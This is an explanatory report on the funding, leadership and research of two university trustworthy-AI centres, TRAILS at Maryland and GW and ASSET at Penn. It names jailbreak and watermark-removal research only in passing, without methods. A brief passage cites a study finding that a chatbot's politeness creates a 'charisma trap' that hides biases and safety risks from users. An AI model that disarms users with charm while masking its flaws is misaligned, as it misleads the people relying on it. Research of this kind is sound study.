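TRAILS awards some of the money as seed grants, which are small awards that let new teams get first results and then apply for larger grants elsewhere. In the first round, TRAILS gave just over $1.5 million to eight projects. In a later round, seven teams received about $750,000 (Maryland Today, *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*). In the fourth round, in August 2026, five teams received just over $515,000 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research*). The average grant has fallen from about $190,000 to about $103,000.

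Hal Daumé III, a Maryland computer scientist, has directed TRAILS from the start and now also directs a newer institute that brings together AI experts from across the Maryland campus. David Broniatowski of GW is deputy director of TRAILS. TRAILS still lists all seven academic leaders from the 2023 announcement, including Tom Goldstein, among its lead faculty. In announcing the 2026 grants, TRAILS says that Maryland and GW lead the institute together, while Ventsias, writing for Maryland about the same grants, says that Maryland leads it.

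### Research on trust and participation

TRAILS divides its research into four areas. Katie Shilton of Maryland leads work on involving the public in the design of AI, and Goldstein leads the development of algorithms and tools, including some that make AI more robust. Broniatowski studies how people make sense of AI systems, and Susan Ariel Aaronson of GW studies how governments and organizations should govern them. Watermarks and defenses against attacks fit mainly into Goldstein's area.

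Daumé justifies this breadth by arguing that people's trust in a system should match how trustworthy it is. They can "overtrust" AI by relying on it for things it can't do, or "undertrust" it and miss its benefits. A teacher who treats a detector's flag as proof of cheating, for example, overtrusts the detector.

The institute's plans for public participation include schoolchildren and congressional staff as well as communities that AI developers have often ignored. In one of the 2026 projects, Robin Butler and Vishnu Kumar of Morgan State and Hassanatu Blake of Maryland are developing a four-course certificate in the responsible use of AI in public health. Students will help design the courses, and the team will study how this affects the students' understanding of AI and their trust in it, but the project is too new to have results.

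According to TRAILS, a study by Michelle Mazurek of Maryland and Adam Aviv of GW found that a chatbot's politeness creates a "charisma trap" that hides subtle biases and safety risks. JailbreakBench would not detect this effect because its judge scores only what a chatbot writes, not how users react to it.

### ASSET and Amazon's student fellowships

ASSET stands for AI-Enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy. The center's *About ASSET* describes plans to bring together researchers in machine learning, programming languages, robotics and other fields, and to hold workshops at Penn's medical school on AI in health care. Soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Penn Engineering reported that more than 40 faculty members and 50 students had joined the center.

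Most of the funding that ASSET has announced comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and goes to doctoral students. ASSET Center's *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students* describes a first gift of $700,000, and Penn Engineering reports a second $700,000 grant for ten projects. Melissa Pappas (2026), in *Twelve ASSET Center Ph.D. Students Named 2026 AWS Fellows*, reports $840,000 for 12 students. The first gift and the 2026 one both come to $70,000 per student. An undated ASSET Center announcement also describes an $840,000 grant. If that was for an earlier year, AWS has given about $3.1 million in total.

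Rajeev Alur, a Penn computer scientist, was ASSET's first director and still spoke for it in April 2026. Melissa Pappas's use of the title "founding director" doesn't mean he has stepped down, because the student newspaper also called him that in 2024. Alur also leads a larger project with the medical school. In 2024 a federal health research agency awarded Penn $7 million over four years for AI that helps doctors treat breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024).

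### Programs and guarantees at ASSET

The ASSET center aims to let designers guarantee that an AI system does what they designed it to do. Scallop, one of the projects funded by the first AWS gift, works toward this by combining neural networks with ordinary programs, a method known as *neurosymbolic* AI. Ziyang Li, a doctoral student of Mayur Naik, developed it as a programming language and open-source framework.

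In a toy example of how such a combination can learn, a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them, but the training data gives only the correct totals. Suppose the network gives the first digit an 80 percent chance of being 3 and a 20 percent chance of being 8, and the second a 70 percent chance of being 4 and a 30 percent chance of being 9. The program can work out the probability of each total, which is 56 percent for 7, 38 percent for 12 and 6 percent for 17. If the correct total is 12, training makes the two pairs that add up to 12 (3 and 9, and 8 and 4) more likely. Over many examples, the network learns to read digits even though nobody labeled them. The addition is always correct because it is ordinary code, but an adversarial example could still make the network misread a digit.

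Several of the 2026 projects concern *uncertainty quantification*, or measuring how far to trust a model's answer. Ryan Chan recently developed a method that uses *conformal inference* to do this for language models' reasoning. Shayan Kiyani, advised by Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, also studies uncertainty in generative AI.

In its basic form, conformal inference replaces a single answer with a set of answers. The software first runs the model on n questions with known answers and gives each correct answer a score, which is higher when the model found that answer less likely. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

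$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as a cutoff, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th score. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the others, its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the set contains it at least 90 percent of the time.

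This guarantee holds for any model, but it is weaker than a certificate against attacks. It holds only when new questions resemble the old ones, and an attacker can choose questions that don't.

### Research older than the institutions

The table compares the first release of the main projects with the founding of TRAILS in mid-2023 and ASSET in summer 2022.

| Research | First released | Institution | Did it exist yet? |
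|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training and patterned clothing | 2019 | TRAILS | No |
| Certificates against altered pixels, patches and poisoning | 2019–2020 | TRAILS | No |
| Green-list watermark | January 2023 | TRAILS | No |
| Opposing theorems on detecting AI text | March and April 2023 | TRAILS | No |
| Binoculars and WAVES | 2024 | TRAILS | Yes |
| Penn's theory of robust learning | 2019–2022 | ASSET | Mostly not |
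| SmoothLLM and PAIR | October 2023 | ASSET | Yes |
| JailbreakBench and RoboPAIR | 2024 | ASSET | Yes |
| RoboGuard | 2025 | ASSET | Yes |

TRAILS includes people on every side of the Maryland dispute over detection. Goldstein, Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang are all members. The dispute began before the institute opened, so TRAILS can't have caused it. Its news page promotes their work, but that isn't evidence that TRAILS funded it, because the page includes news from 2022, before the institute existed.

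### Who paid for the research

Acknowledgments are better evidence. The table lists the funders that Goldstein's and Feizi's groups thanked, respectively, in their papers on the green-list watermark and on whether AI text can be reliably detected. GARD is a program to protect machine learning from deception, run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency.

| Funder | Green-list watermark | Feizi's detection paper |
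|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Yes | No |
| Other NSF grants | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, outside TRAILS | No | Yes |
| DARPA's GARD program | Yes | Yes |
| Military research offices | Navy, Air Force | Navy, Army |
| Companies | Amazon, Capital One | Amazon, Capital One, Meta |
| Charitable funders | Open Philanthropy | None |

Goldstein's group cites the TRAILS award by number, so the institute supported the watermark paper. But the group released the watermark more than four months before the award began, so TRAILS money probably helped with later revisions and not with the original idea. The acknowledgments don't give the amount each funder contributed.

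Several funders supported both the paper that introduced the watermark and the paper that showed how to remove it. This makes sense for a program like GARD, since a defense needs testing by people who want to break it.

TRAILS members have continued to get large grants from other funders. Feizi, Huang and Andrew Wilson of New York University received $1.8 million from DARPA to develop benchmarks that can help guarantee the accuracy and robustness of language models. TRAILS announced the award, which is larger than the total the institute gave out in its first seed round. Feizi is also part of a $7.5 million project across several institutions on the mathematical foundations of trustworthy AI.

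At Penn, the clearest link between ASSET's funding and the jailbreak research is Alexander Robey, one of the ten students funded by the first AWS gift. However, the announcement describes his project as making deep learning robust to changes in lighting, background and weather. That matches the part of his thesis about new environments, not SmoothLLM or PAIR. The gift may have given him time for other research, but the announcement doesn't show that Amazon chose to fund work on jailbreaks. The gift also funded Anton Xue, who led a Penn team that made Lipschitz estimates faster to compute.

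The ASSET Center's home page features the robot jailbreaks and a fellowship that Eric Wong won from Schmidt Sciences, a separate funder. None of the 12 project descriptions for the 2026 AWS fellows mentions jailbreaks, watermarks or detecting AI text. Wong's student Casey Goldberg studies how models represent concepts, and Josh Ludan, whom Chris Callison-Burch co-advises, works on combining molecular data with scientific text.

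### Standards, companies and government advice

NIST helps fund TRAILS, and the 2023 announcement said that NIST staff would also work with the institute on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods for trustworthy AI. NIST director Laurie Locascio said at the time that the ability to measure AI's trustworthiness was limited. Laura Fichtner, a TRAILS postdoctoral researcher, has since argued that evaluators should use technical metrics and also consult people with different viewpoints, while efforts to write national standards continue.

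In another of the institute's 2026 seed projects, Joseph Dunne of GW, with Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland, will study how officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., apply general AI principles to everyday decisions. They will then write guidance for cities and counties. Huang's work has been used more directly in industry. Testers used a framework from Maryland to check the safety of a new Meta model that handles more than one kind of input, and Huang co-leads the effort.

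ASSET also has links to companies other than Amazon. Penn Center for Innovation's *New ASSET Center* describes plans for a corporate affiliates program. In 2024 Penn's engineering school joined the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Intel, and Alur said that the alliance's mission fitted ASSET's work (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Engineering joins new artificial intelligence alliance*, 2024).

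Alur has also helped inform federal research policy. In February 2025 he organized an NSF workshop at Penn that produced the report *Science of Safe AI* (2025). René Vidal of Penn led one of the discussions, and researchers from NASA, Cornell and the University of Texas at Austin led the others. NSF staff and researchers from IBM and several other universities also took part.
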